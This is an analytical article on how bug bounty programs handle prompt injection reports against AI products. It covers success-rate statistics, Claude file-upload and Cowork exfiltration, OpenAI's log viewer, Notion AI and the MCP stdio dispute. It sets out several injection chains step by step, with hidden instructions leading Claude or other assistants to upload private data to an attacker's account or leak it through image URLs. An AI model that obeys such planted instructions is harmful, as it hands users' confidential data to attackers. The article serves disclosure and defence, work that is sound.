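A similar pattern appears in system cards, the documents developers release with a model to describe its tests and risks. Anthropic's cards report how often prompt injection succeeds on the first attempt and how often it succeeds at least once in a longer series. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes later results for series of 15 attempts, including Anthropic's tests of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 from series of 200 attempts in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

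The last column below shows the formula's predictions, assuming every attempt has the same chance of success and is independent of the others. The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank all the models.

| Model | One attempt | Length of series | At least one success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
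| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured figures are all lower than the predictions. One likely reason is that a benchmark averages over easy and hard cases. If an attacker had a 7.5 percent chance per attempt in 63 percent of the cases and no chance in the others, the Opus 4.5 results would be 4.7, 34 and 63 percent, almost exactly the published figures. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't establish how hard the cases were.

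In that mixture, no single attack comes near OpenAI's 50 percent threshold. A program that applied the threshold strictly would reject reports of all of them, yet an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed in nearly two thirds of the cases. A real exploit may do better than a benchmark average, since a researcher can keep refining one prompt until it works most of the time. An attacker can also change the text between attempts, while a triager repeats the text in the report. The cards therefore measure a danger that a single-attempt threshold leaves out, but they do not predict how many submissions would pass.

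VentureBeat compared the documents for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 models and Meta's Llama models, and found results for repeated prompt injection attempts only in Anthropic's. OpenAI gave a single score, from a test of known attacks on connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services such as email. Google published no prompt injection results.

The success rate also depends on the product around the model. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 78.6 percent of the computer-use series but in none of 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. Extra safeguards lowered the computer-use figure to 57.1 percent. A success rate in a bug report therefore means little unless the researcher also names the product and its settings.

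Newer models resist these attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, and Anthropic later described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. But observing no successes only puts an upper bound on the true success rate. Willison (2026) discusses a case where 6,000 injection attempts failed. For another 6,000 attempts by the same people using the same methods, the true rate would very probably be below 0.05 percent. Willison points out that this guarantees nothing against an attacker with a more sophisticated approach, and no formula based on past failures can provide that guarantee.

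### Is 50 percent too high?

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls the 50 percent requirement "far too high of a burden", because a vulnerability can do substantial damage even if it works in only one scenario. The post recommends a much lower threshold, or accepting a single demonstrated case. Its example is a terrorist group that needs only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon.

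That example does not fit the rule it is used to criticize, since jailbreaks are outside the program. The post itself describes a separate OpenAI bounty that pays $25,000 for a jailbreak that gets answers to all five questions in a biological safety set. But the argument also applies to agent hijacking, where one message can go to many people. If an attack works 8 percent of the time, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 users can expect about 80 successes, provided all their agents read it. Even with 50 users, the chance of at least one success is 98 percent.

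Attackers may also be willing to try far more often than a triager would. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 participants in a Gray Swan competition made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, an average of almost 600 per participant. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Outside a competition, the victim might notice any failed attempt, so an attacker with one particular target may not get hundreds of chances.

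It is easy to overstate the damage from a low success rate. Pan argues that if an agent makes a million tool calls a day and one of them can send money, an 8 percent attack would cause 80,000 unauthorized transfers a day. This treats success per attack as if it were success per ordinary use. The 8 percent applies only when the agent has read the attacker's text and is able to send money. The expected number of incidents is

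N · e · p

where N is the number of uses, e the share of uses that expose the agent to the attack, and p the success rate per exposure. Pan's figure requires e to be 1, which would mean that hostile text reaches the agent on every call. If it reaches one call in 10,000, there are 100 exposures and about eight transfers a day. Eight thefts a day would still be an emergency for most companies, so Pan's case for accepting such a report survives the correction.

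The distinction also matters for severity. The mail-assistant attack works in 30 percent of summaries. If only 40 percent of people who receive the hostile email ask their assistant for a summary, the attack succeeds against 12 percent of recipients. A triager who requests a summary every time is measuring the 30 percent rate, which is the sensible figure to compare with a reproducibility threshold. The 12 percent rate is more useful for estimating how many customers would lose data.

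The main argument for a threshold is the time it takes to check reports. Suppose a program receives 100 hijacking reports, of which 70 are worthless, a share in line with HackerOne's estimate for submissions in general. At three minutes per attempt, testing each worthless report five times takes 17.5 hours. Testing each one 36 times, to catch attacks that succeed 8 percent of the time, takes 126 hours. A script could automate the attempts and reduce the labor, but somebody has to write it, and an agent that works through a browser and a live email account is harder to script than a text prompt.

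A high success rate also makes it easier to tell whether a fix worked. If an attack succeeded half the time before a change, five failures in a row afterwards are good evidence of improvement. If it succeeded 8 percent of the time, the engineer needs 36. Partial fixes take many more attempts to confirm. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 50 to 25 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, an engineer needs about 55 attempts before the change and 55 after it. Detecting a drop from 8 to 4 percent takes about 550 before and 550 after.

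This argument is weak when the fix is to a deterministic component outside the model, such as how the mail application loads images, because an engineer can check the fix in one attempt. OpenAI's requirement for clear corrective steps already favors such flaws. For them, a 50 percent minimum does little except give OpenAI a reason to reject the report.

The number of rewards doesn't show whether the threshold is keeping good reports out, because nobody outside OpenAI and Bugcrowd knows how many reports the safety program received or why it turned reports down. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found two rewarded vulnerabilities on the program's page a few days after launch, with an average payment of $500. By the time of the forum post, the total was six, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the program's minimum. OpenAI's security program had rewarded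 409 vulnerabilities in about three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The best guess in the forum post is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust.

Pan proposes replacing the minimum rate with a minimum standard of evidence. The researcher would supply the prompt, the model version and settings, the number of successes in at least 20 attempts, and a log of one complete success. Payment would rise with the success rate. This would let in the rare but serious attacks raised in the forum post and give the triager a claim to test. For example, 12 successes in 50 attempts imply a true rate between about 13 and 38 percent. Twenty straight failures would put that range in doubt.

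Twenty attempts are too few, however, for the attack Pan uses as an example. At an 8 percent success rate, a researcher who made 20 attempts would have a 19 percent chance of seeing no success. A program that wants such reports would have to ask for more attempts when success rates are low, perhaps 100, and let researchers make them without blocking their test accounts.

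## Closed as out of scope or expected behavior: Claude's file uploads and the Model Context Protocol

Even when a researcher has measured the success rate carefully, a triager may close the report as outside the program's scope. In October 2025 a reviewer gave that reason for closing a report that a malicious document could make Anthropic's Claude send a user's data to an attacker. Anthropic reversed the decision five days later. In 2026 Anthropic gave a similar answer to researchers who objected to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI products to other software, and declined to change the design.

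### A stolen conversation and a one-hour closure

Claude can write and run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. Shortly before the report, Anthropic began letting this code make network requests. By default, the code could contact only a short list of approved addresses, described as "package managers", the services programmers use to download software.

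The security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the first address on the list was api.anthropic.com, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Developers use this address to reach Claude from their own programs, and they can also upload files there. Each request carries an API key, a secret code that determines which account the request belongs to. Rehberger's attack was an indirect prompt injection that used this upload feature:

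1. The victim asks Claude to summarize a document that contains the attacker's instructions.
2. Claude follows the instructions, looks up the victim's most recent conversation and saves it as a file in the sandbox.
3. Claude runs code that uploads the file to Anthropic with the attacker's API key.
4. The file appears in the attacker's account, where the attacker can open it.

One upload could carry up to 30 megabytes, and the attacker could ask for several.

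The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, which he did not record. For some time afterward he couldn't repeat it because Claude refused the instructions. He later got it working again and filmed a demonstration. Rehberger doesn't say how many attempts he made, so the first success may have been luck, or something may have changed after it. A triager who tested the same document while he was unable to repeat the attack would have seen Claude refuse.

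As far as the reply shows, the triage decision did not depend on any such test. Rehberger reported the attack through HackerOne on October 25, 2025. An hour later the reviewer closed the report as "explicitly out of scope", saying it was a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed because the default network settings let the data out. He wrote that safety protects people from accidents, while security protects them from adversaries.

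On October 30 Anthropic told Rehberger that data exfiltration flaws of this kind were in scope and that closing his report had been a mistake, which his post attributes to a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic contacted him after he had published the attack. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that publication prompted Anthropic to reconsider the report.

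### How a triager could read data theft as a content issue

Anthropic's HackerOne policy in force that day, posted on October 7, covered technical vulnerabilities such as misconfigurations (Anthropic, 2026). The exclusions, which Anthropic could apply at its discretion, included "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and "content issues with model prompts and responses". Researchers were to send jailbreaks and other safety concerns to a separate email address.

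Rehberger's report can be made to fit both exclusions. He wrote hostile text to make Claude misbehave, which resembles adversarial testing of a model. Claude responded with code it should have refused to write, which resembles a content issue. Anthropic's documentation warned that someone could trick Claude into sending information to third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if necessary. A triager who knew of this warning might have taken the attack for a known limitation of the model.

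The reviewer's description of the problem as model safety covers Claude's obedience but leaves out the network rule. Unlike an ordinary jailbreak, Rehberger's attack did its harm outside the model's text. A private conversation ended up in a stranger's account because the sandbox accepted any API key.

The network rule behind this flaw did not vary between attempts, so an engineer could have tested it separately, even while Claude was refusing Rehberger's document. The engineer could have set up two test accounts and uploaded a harmless file from the first account's sandbox using the second account's key. If the file arrived in the second account, that would show that the sandbox let data out to an unrelated account.

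Researchers can make the mistake less likely by reporting the access-control failure first, under a title such as "Sandbox accepts another customer's API key", and then presenting the injected document as evidence that an attacker can reach it. A title about tricking Claude can lead the triager to check the list of model exclusions.

### The same route in Claude Cowork

In January 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer. Two days later, the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which demonstrates the same kind of theft. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential real estate documents, along with a Word file that supposedly explained how to analyze them. Hidden text in the Word file told Claude to upload the largest available document to the attacker's Anthropic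 account. Claude uploaded a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers without needing a person's approval.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for this demonstration. The company considered Claude Opus 4.5 more resistant to injection, but in another test Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records by the same route.

According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding without fixing it. If so, the October correction changed the report's status but left the weakness in place, and a new product, Cowork, had the same weakness about three months later. PromptArmor published immediately because Anthropic had already acknowledged the risk and was asking users to manage it. Anthropic told them to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and watch for suspicious actions, while also encouraging them to let Cowork organize their desktops.

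Anthropic later treated the weakness as its own engineering failure. *How we contain Claude across products*, which Willison (2026) linked to on May 30, describes it under the heading "Risk we missed". Cowork has to contact api.anthropic.com to work. A proxy, software that checks outgoing traffic, compared each request's destination with the approved list but did not check whose account the request would use. Anthropic's engineers concluded that approving an address means approving everything someone can do there. They say the proxy was the part that failed in their "most consequential incident".

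The fix was a new proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer where its code runs. The proxy passes requests to Anthropic's address only if they carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Rehberger had recommended essentially this in October, when he suggested that the sandbox restrict Claude to the logged-in user's account.

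Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1 percent of single attempts on a prompt injection benchmark. At that rate, a triager would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Testing the proxy takes only one request that it should block. As models get better at refusing, triagers who require the whole attack to work will reject more reports of real vulnerabilities in the surrounding software.

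Low benchmark rates also depend on how the instructions reach the model. During an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, Anthropic's model-level defenses had nothing unusual to detect. A rule that blocked the outgoing request would have stopped the theft regardless of who wrote the prompt.

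Log checks can help settle a suspected leak between customers, but they are less useful for this kind of attack. Anthropic says its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's software. After a successful injection, the log shows an authorized call. An investigator would need to know which sandbox the request came from, and before the fix that information was available only inside the virtual machine.

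Others besides Rehberger and PromptArmor found ways to get data out through Anthropic's own infrastructure. VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* reports that Oasis Security combined permitted connections of this kind with a link that filled Claude's input box with partly invisible instructions. A later report, which Willison discussed in July 2026, concerned Claude's web-fetching tool.

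### Anthropic's policy up to the public bounty

The program in force in October 2025 accepted vulnerability reports without promising payment. The table lists the policy changes that affected researchers most.

| Date of version | Change |
|---|---|
| September 27, 2024 | Researchers must use a HackerOne email address for test accounts |
| October 25, 2024 | Jailbreaks and safety concerns go to a dedicated model bug bounty address |
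| February 14, 2025 | Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing |
| October 7, 2025 | Researchers confirm that they are the rightful authors of their reports |
| February 23, 2026 | Researchers must validate each flaw and supply a working proof of concept |
| May 7, 2026 | The program stops taking reports and sends researchers to a public bounty |

Every version of the policy from September 2024 to February 2026 excludes adversarial testing and content issues in the same words. Anthropic told Rehberger in October that data exfiltration was in scope, but it left both exclusions unchanged when it edited the policy four months later. A new triager who relied on the February text could have made the same mistake.

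The public bounty policy that Anthropic posted on May 7 is clearer about its purpose, which is to find vulnerabilities "in our infrastructure and code". It excludes "issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. It no longer lists the old exclusions for adversarial testing and for content issues with prompts. Rehberger's report would fit this policy better, since the network rule is plainly infrastructure.

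However, the new policy did not mention prompt injection. Claude following a hidden instruction is still a model response, so a triager who looked only at that step could again close the report as out of scope. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by adding one sentence that puts injections in scope when they expose private data or cause unauthorized actions.

Anthropic's policy asks for "detailed reports with reproducible steps", and reports without enough detail to reproduce the issue aren't eligible for a reward. Unlike OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, the policy has no minimum success rate. Someone whose attack works three times in ten could argue that the steps are reproducible, because anyone who repeats them enough times will see the result. It's unclear from the policy whether Anthropic would accept this argument.

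When several people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays for the first report received, "provided that it can be fully reproduced". If the first researcher's attack works only occasionally and the triager sees it fail, a second researcher who later submits a more reliable version might collect the reward for the same flaw. The first researcher can best guard against this by including a test of the deterministic part of the attack, such as the two-account upload.

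Two other rules would have affected the Claude cases. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it only to document a risk, for example by adding a warning instead of a fix. It also classes findings in research previews as non-core for the first month after release. PromptArmor published its Cowork attack on the product's third day, so a similar finding would now be classed as non-core.

The policy also defines some behavior as the user's responsibility. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software may then run those files. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability, because the user chose the mode. Reproducing the behavior cannot overturn a closure on this ground, since Anthropic already accepts that it occurs.

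### The Model Context Protocol dispute

A larger disagreement of this kind arose over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An AI product uses the protocol to connect to a server, a program that gives the product access to something else, such as a company database. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025.

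In stdio mode, the AI product starts the server on the same computer by running a command from the product's settings. If an attacker can change those settings, the product will run the attacker's command with the product's own access.

In April 2026 the security firm OX Security argued that this was a flaw in the protocol. Its *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes it as a design decision that every developer using Anthropic's official software kits inherits. OX executed commands on six production platforms and listed ten affected products, three of which had patches at publication.

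OX argued for a central fix because repairing products individually is slow. After more than 30 separate disclosures, developers could still inherit the underlying behavior. OX proposed that the official kits run only commands declared in advance in a manifest, or only those on an approved list. In its view, changing the kits would protect all the products built on them at the same time.

Anthropic called the behavior expected after OX contacted it on January 7. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes the company as saying "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". On this view, stdio exists to start the program named in the settings, and a developer who lets strangers write to those settings is at fault. OX reports that Anthropic held developers responsible for sanitizing input and did not object to publication.

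Several makers of related software gave similar answers. FastMCP's maintainers said that starting a program was part of the specification, LangChain's said each application's author was responsible, and Cursor pointed out that the user has to accept a change to the settings. Flyingpenguin takes the agreement as a sign of poor threat modeling, but it could just as well reflect a common view among programmers that software that launches other programs must trust its own settings. These companies build on the same protocol, so their agreement is weak evidence for either interpretation.

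The Model Context Protocol's documentation lists intentional behaviors that do not count as vulnerabilities. One is an attack between a stdio client and the server it has started, since both may run with equal privileges. This exclusion does not cover many of OX's examples, in which the attacker was neither the client nor the server but an outsider who reached the settings through a product's web interface.

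### Who should block the unwanted command

OX's best evidence is that many development teams made the same mistake. When a default repeatedly leads competent people into serious flaws, its designer has a reason to change it, even if the documentation makes someone else responsible. The figure of 200,000 servers is weaker evidence because it is an upper estimate. Flyingpenguin puts the number of public servers that OX confirmed as vulnerable at 7,374. The 150 million downloads don't measure exposure, because one developer can download a package many times and may never connect it to outside input.

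OX's own findings also include evidence against its remedy. One of the ten products, Upsonic, already had a list of approved commands, and OX got around it by passing arguments to permitted programs. Anthropic's engineers learned of the same weakness from Cowork, where the attacker used an approved address for an unapproved purpose. A list in the official kits would block simple attacks, but developers would still have to control what reaches the settings. Manifests would also raise the problem of whom to trust, since OX placed a malicious test entry in nine of 11 MCP registries.

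Anthropic has accepted responsibility for a similar problem in its own product. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported that Claude Code could run commands from a downloaded project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code to read those settings only after the user agrees. The company can argue that the cases differ because the Claude Code user had not yet approved anything, while an MCP application is supposed to have checked its settings already. That distinction is coherent, but the application's users still depend on a check that many developers have failed to make.

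None of this depended on varying outputs. A product in stdio mode runs the configured command every time, and OX and Anthropic agreed on what happens. The partial exception is an attack on the coding tool Windsurf, where injected text leads to a command running on the user's computer, because the model might follow that text in only some attempts. Anthropic's answer would be the same whether the attack worked 10 percent or 100 percent of the time, since the company disputed who was to blame, not the evidence.

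Rehberger's case was easier to correct than OX's because Anthropic had closed the report in error under its own rules, as it recognized once it saw that its program covered data exfiltration. OX was asking Anthropic to change its rules about who must prevent the harm. Evidence about how often developers get the check wrong and what a safer default would break could settle that question, but more test runs could not.

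A closure as expected behavior is therefore most useful when it identifies who should act. Otherwise the researcher has to find every affected developer, as OX did. The Model Context Protocol project now has a security group whose responsibilities include process isolation in stdio mode. The group also helps people who have filed a private report reach the right maintainer.

Later findings support part of Anthropic's argument. In November 2026, Matthews reported that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP, including one that let its researchers bypass authentication checks in a server made by Amazon Web Services. Alt Security's co-founder Noa Hen attributed the flaws mainly to how developers had implemented the protocol. A safer stdio mode would not have prevented an authentication bypass, so these findings don't test OX's proposal directly. Hen also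 argued that the industry had adopted the standard before putting enough safeguards in place. Many of the flaws her team had reported privately were still unfixed.

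## Closed as not applicable: OpenAI's log viewer and Notion AI

In December 2025, platform triagers closed two reports as not applicable before the vendors' own security teams had seen them, whereas Anthropic had considered OX's complaint about the Model Context Protocol before rejecting it. PromptArmor, the firm behind the Claude Cowork demonstration, had submitted both reports, one about OpenAI's developer platform and the other about Notion, a workspace application for documents and notes. Both vendors accepted the findings once PromptArmor published them.

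### A blocked reply that leaked from the log page

Companies build their own AI features by sending requests to OpenAI's models from their software. OpenAI stores these exchanges in a log, which the company's developers can read on a web page. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* shows how an outsider could steal data through that page. For the demonstration, the firm built a mock tool that helps a bank check a new customer's identity:

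1. The tool gives the model six sources about the customer. One is text scraped from the web, where the attacker has planted instructions.
2. The model follows the instructions and writes an image link in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The link points to the attacker's server, and the model adds the customer's private data to the end of the address.
3. A second model, which screens replies, flags this one, and the tool does not display it.
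4. A developer opens the flagged conversation on OpenAI's log page to see what went wrong.
5. The page displays the link as an image. To fetch it, the developer's browser sends the whole address to the attacker's server, including the passport details and financial records.

The screening worked, but it also led the developer to open the one reply that could do harm. Other defenses can have the same effect. If an application strips out the image link, the user may see an oddly empty reply and click "thumbs down", which can also send the conversation for review. PromptArmor found that images also loaded in the preview screens where developers try out new chats, assistants and agents.

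PromptArmor submitted the report to OpenAI's Bugcrowd program on November 17, 2025. It sent step-by-step instructions on November 20 and answered clarification questions on November 24, 25 and 26. Bugcrowd closed the report as not applicable on December 4. After PromptArmor published the attack, OpenAI confirmed the flaw and reopened the report on January 22, 2026. According to PromptArmor's update, OpenAI had not seen the original submission because Bugcrowd triaged it. PromptArmor also wrote that OpenAI was working on a fix, but gave no completion date.

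### A permission request that came too late

In the attack described in PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, a user uploads a job applicant's résumé and asks Notion's assistant to update a hiring tracker. The résumé contains instructions in one-point white type, covered by a white image. The assistant collects the tracker's text, appends it to a URL on the attacker's server and inserts an image with that URL into the page.

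Notion then asks the user whether to trust the external site, but by then it has already saved the edit and the user's browser has requested the image. The attacker receives salary expectations and notes on candidates even if the user refuses.

PromptArmor reported this through HackerOne on December 24, 2025, and supplied a reformatted write-up the same day at the triager's request. HackerOne closed the report as not applicable on December 29. PromptArmor published its findings on January 7, 2026, and Notion contacted the firm that day to explain that HackerOne had triaged the report before it reached Notion's team. By that night, Notion had a fix running for the assistant's edits to documents. PromptArmor had also found that Notion Mail's drafting assistant could leak data through images, but it listed no fix for that in its timeline.

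The closure is hard to reconcile with the program's rules. Notion's policy at the time accepted prompt injection reports that demonstrated a security impact, such as "data leaked outside of the workspace," and the theft of the hiring tracker met that condition. In the month before the report, Notion had also put the use of invisible characters to alter AI responses in scope, on the same condition.

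Two exclusions in the same policy could still have misled a triager. One covers "engineered prompts" that produce inappropriate responses. The other covers missing best practices in a content security policy, which restricts where a page may load images from. PromptArmor recommended such a policy as one of its remedies, so a hurried triager might have thought the report was only about a missing safeguard.

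### What varied and what did not

As in the mail-assistant example, the decisive defect in both products was that a page loaded an image from an address an attacker had chosen, which is ordinary software behavior. The model's variability affected only whether that address got into the page.

| | OpenAI's log page | Notion AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can vary between attempts | Whether the model obeys the planted web text | Whether the assistant obeys the résumé, and whether Notion's upload scanner objects |
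| Stays the same | The page loads the image when a developer opens the log | The browser loads the image before the user answers the permission request |
| Test without an injection | Ask the model to reply with an image link to a test server, then open the log | Ask the assistant to insert an image from a test server, and leave the permission request unanswered |
| Sign of the flaw | The test server receives a request | The test server receives a request before anyone gives permission |

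PromptArmor drew the same distinction in its Notion article. Notion uses a language model to scan uploaded files and warn about malicious ones. PromptArmor did not focus on bypassing this scanner because it was demonstrating how data left Notion rather than how the instructions got in. A triager who uploaded the résumé and saw a warning would have tested only the scanner. An attacker could put the same instructions on a web page, which Notion did not appear to scan.

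A low success rate also gives little protection in the log viewer case. Suppose 200 identity checks include the poisoned web text and the model follows it in 10 percent of them. The log then contains about 20 replies with the attacker's link. If the screening model flags them all and a developer reviews each one, data from all 20 customers leaks. A triager who tried the full attack five times would have a 59 percent chance of never seeing it succeed.

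To find the shorter test, a triager has to know that browsers fetch images without a click and that a web address can carry data to whoever runs the server. For the log page, the triager also needs to know that OpenAI keeps replies the customer's application has blocked, and that developers read them there. For Notion, the order of events matters, and the triager can check it by watching the test server while the permission request is still open. Beyond these facts about web security and the two products, the triager only needs to know that text from an outsider can influence what a language model writes, which is the premise of any prompt injection report.

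In takira's Hacker News thread *OpenAI API Logs*, Simon Willison likened the log page flaw to stored cross-site scripting, an attack already familiar to web security specialists. An attacker plants code in a record, and the code runs in the browser of an employee who later opens it. An image link can't run code, but it can send data out in much the same way.

Similar leaks had occurred in other AI products, and in Notion itself. In September 2025, Willison described an attack using a PDF with instructions for Notion's assistant to put private data into a URL and pass it to the web search tool. One proposed short-term fix was to stop the tool from accepting URLs. In May 2026, Willison (2026) discussed a Microsoft product whose agent could send messages containing external images. Opening such a message could leak download links for the user's OneDrive files. In each case, a software change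 could block the leak even if the model followed the attacker's instructions.

### Did the triagers lack machine learning expertise?

Willison concluded from the OpenAI closure that Bugcrowd's process was flawed, and that the people deciding "don't understand the consequences of this kind of bug." Pen Test Partners, a security testing firm, complains more broadly in *AI noise and the effect its having on vulnerability disclosure programs* that junior analysts at bug bounty platforms do not always recognize how severe a flaw is. Either complaint could easily lead someone to claim that triagers don't know enough about machine learning.

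The direct evidence supports less than that. The reversals show that both reports described real flaws, and the vendors' explanations, as PromptArmor relays them, show that platform staff made the decisions. But PromptArmor's timelines record only the label on each closure, not the triager's reasoning. Two reversals also can't show how often such mistakes happen, because researchers have little reason to publish reports that were rightly closed.

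Similar disputes arise over flaws unrelated to language models. A researcher posting on Hacker News as bflesch complained that Bugcrowd staff would not run a single command to reproduce a web flaw at OpenAI or forward the report. This is only the researcher's account, but if it is accurate, knowledge of machine learning would not have helped.

Notion has had another disputed closure. According to VPNCentral's *Public Notion pages leaked editor emails and profile photos, researchers say*, someone reported in 2022 that public Notion pages exposed their editors' email addresses. The submission was reportedly marked as informative or out of scope, but in 2026 Notion called the behavior unacceptable. Notion's February 2026 policy still excluded identity information on published pages, so the original triager may have been following the rules.

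Staff at an AI company can make the same judgment. In August 2025 the security firm LayerX told Perplexity that a single crafted link could make its AI browser, Comet, send out a user's emails and calendar data, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Perplexity's security team marked the finding as not applicable because it was "a simple prompt injection, which is not leading to any impact," as quoted in BleepingComputer's *CommetJacking attack tricks Comet browser into stealing emails*. In a statement to TIME, quoted by Valasys Media, Perplexity later called the report vague and said it had deployed a fix.

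Perplexity's reason suggests that its team recognized a prompt injection but did not trace the data to where it left the product, which is a more specific error than ignorance of machine learning. The triagers at Bugcrowd and HackerOne may have made the same error, but none of their known writing confirms it.

### Unclear responsibility and confusing reports

A triager could also have understood the log page attack but blamed OpenAI's customer. In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP*, a malicious form submission makes a sales agent email customer records to an attacker. OpenAI knew about the problem and recommended protections for users to set up. PromptArmor sees a pattern of AI applications leaving such protection to their users.

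One reader in takira's thread defended that position for the log page too, arguing that developers should not send secrets to an outside company. But in PromptArmor's demonstration, the developer's defense blocked the reply, and OpenAI's log page then displayed it. OpenAI controls that page, and its customers can't change how it loads images.

The way PromptArmor presented the attack may have contributed. Another reader of the article thought the attacker was the application's own developer, who already had access to the data, which would mean there was no vulnerability. PromptArmor later added a paragraph explaining that the attacker is a third party. A third reader found the tone annoying and wondered whether PromptArmor had left out or failed to explain a crucial detail in its report. This reader suggested opening with a plain statement that the log page can load images from any address.

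PromptArmor wrote both reports, and triagers on both platforms asked it for more information or a different format, so unclear writing could explain both closures. Notion's engineers, however, confirmed and fixed the flaw within a day of the article's publication. They may have read a clearer description than the triager did, but they also knew the product.

Johann Rehberger, whose report on Claude's file uploads Anthropic first rejected and then accepted, described a similar experience in the thread. In December he had reported a way to steal data through OpenAI's Agent Builder, and that report was also closed as not applicable. He did not know whether anyone at OpenAI had seen it. If his finding was valid, PromptArmor's writing cannot be the whole explanation. But OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the finding when he commented, so it is weaker evidence than the two reversals.

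As with Rehberger's Claude report, a title that named the software defect might have helped. A triager could check "Notion loads AI-inserted images before the user approves them" in a few minutes, while a title about a missing content security policy would direct them to one of Notion's exclusions.

### Speed, workload and the cost of a wrong closure

Rehberger wrote that platforms may evaluate triagers on how fast they respond and close tickets, not on the quality of the reports they help produce. He called this the only explanation he had, and offered no inside knowledge of the evaluations.

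Bug bounty platforms advertise fast responses. HackerOne (2025) reports an average first response time of 11 hours, and YesWeHack reports five to six hours against a target of two business days. These company-wide averages don't show whether an individual triager gains anything by closing a report quickly.

The workload is more informative. HackerOne reported more than 45 analysts handling over 4,000 reports a week, roughly 90 each, which leaves less than half an hour per report in a 40-hour week. Analysts can dismiss spam in seconds, leaving more time for harder cases, but following PromptArmor's full demonstration meant building an application and poisoning one of its sources. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates the surge in reports written with AI to February 2026, too late to explain either closure.

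A simple rush to close tickets doesn't explain the dates, either. Bugcrowd kept the OpenAI report open for 17 days and asked several rounds of questions. HackerOne closed the Notion report after five days, over Christmas, although Notion's target allowed ten business days for triage.

Even without a speed target, a triager who is unsure about a report has a reason to close it. The vendor sees every worthless report that the triager forwards, but usually learns about a wrongly closed one only by looking through closed reports or reading about the flaw in public. HackerOne's brochure promotes its triage by quoting a security director at Zebra Technologies who gets "nearly zero false positives" from it.

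Triagers also work on many products they do not use. In *The View from the Other Side*, Pohekar, a HackerOne analyst, warns researchers that a triager may be visiting an application for the first time to validate their report. Nitu, writing about automated reviewers at Splunk, similarly argues in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* that a general language model cannot triage reliably until someone teaches it the product's architecture, documentation and known false positives.

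The most plausible explanation for the log page closure is that the triager didn't know the product. Someone who had never used OpenAI's developer platform could easily have concluded that the attack ended when the application blocked the reply. Unfamiliarity explains the Notion closure less well, because the leak and the permission request both occur on the page where the user is working. It seems at least as likely that the triager misread the scope rules or the report.

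### Specialist triage for AI products

The platforms' public descriptions give little sign of a separate team for flaws in AI products. HackerOne's 2025 brochure lists its analysts' expertise by type of product, including web, mobile, firmware and hardware. It mentions language models only in the profile of one team lead. The company's current triage service page describes analysts with expertise in vulnerability assessment and mentions AI as a tool they use.

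According to Lee, HackerOne's system for matching reports with analysts considers the analyst's skills, the severity of the report and the researcher's record. HackerOne extended the system to all standard triage after the February surge, so it may not have routed the Notion report. Lee does not specify whether knowledge of AI flaws counts as a separate skill.

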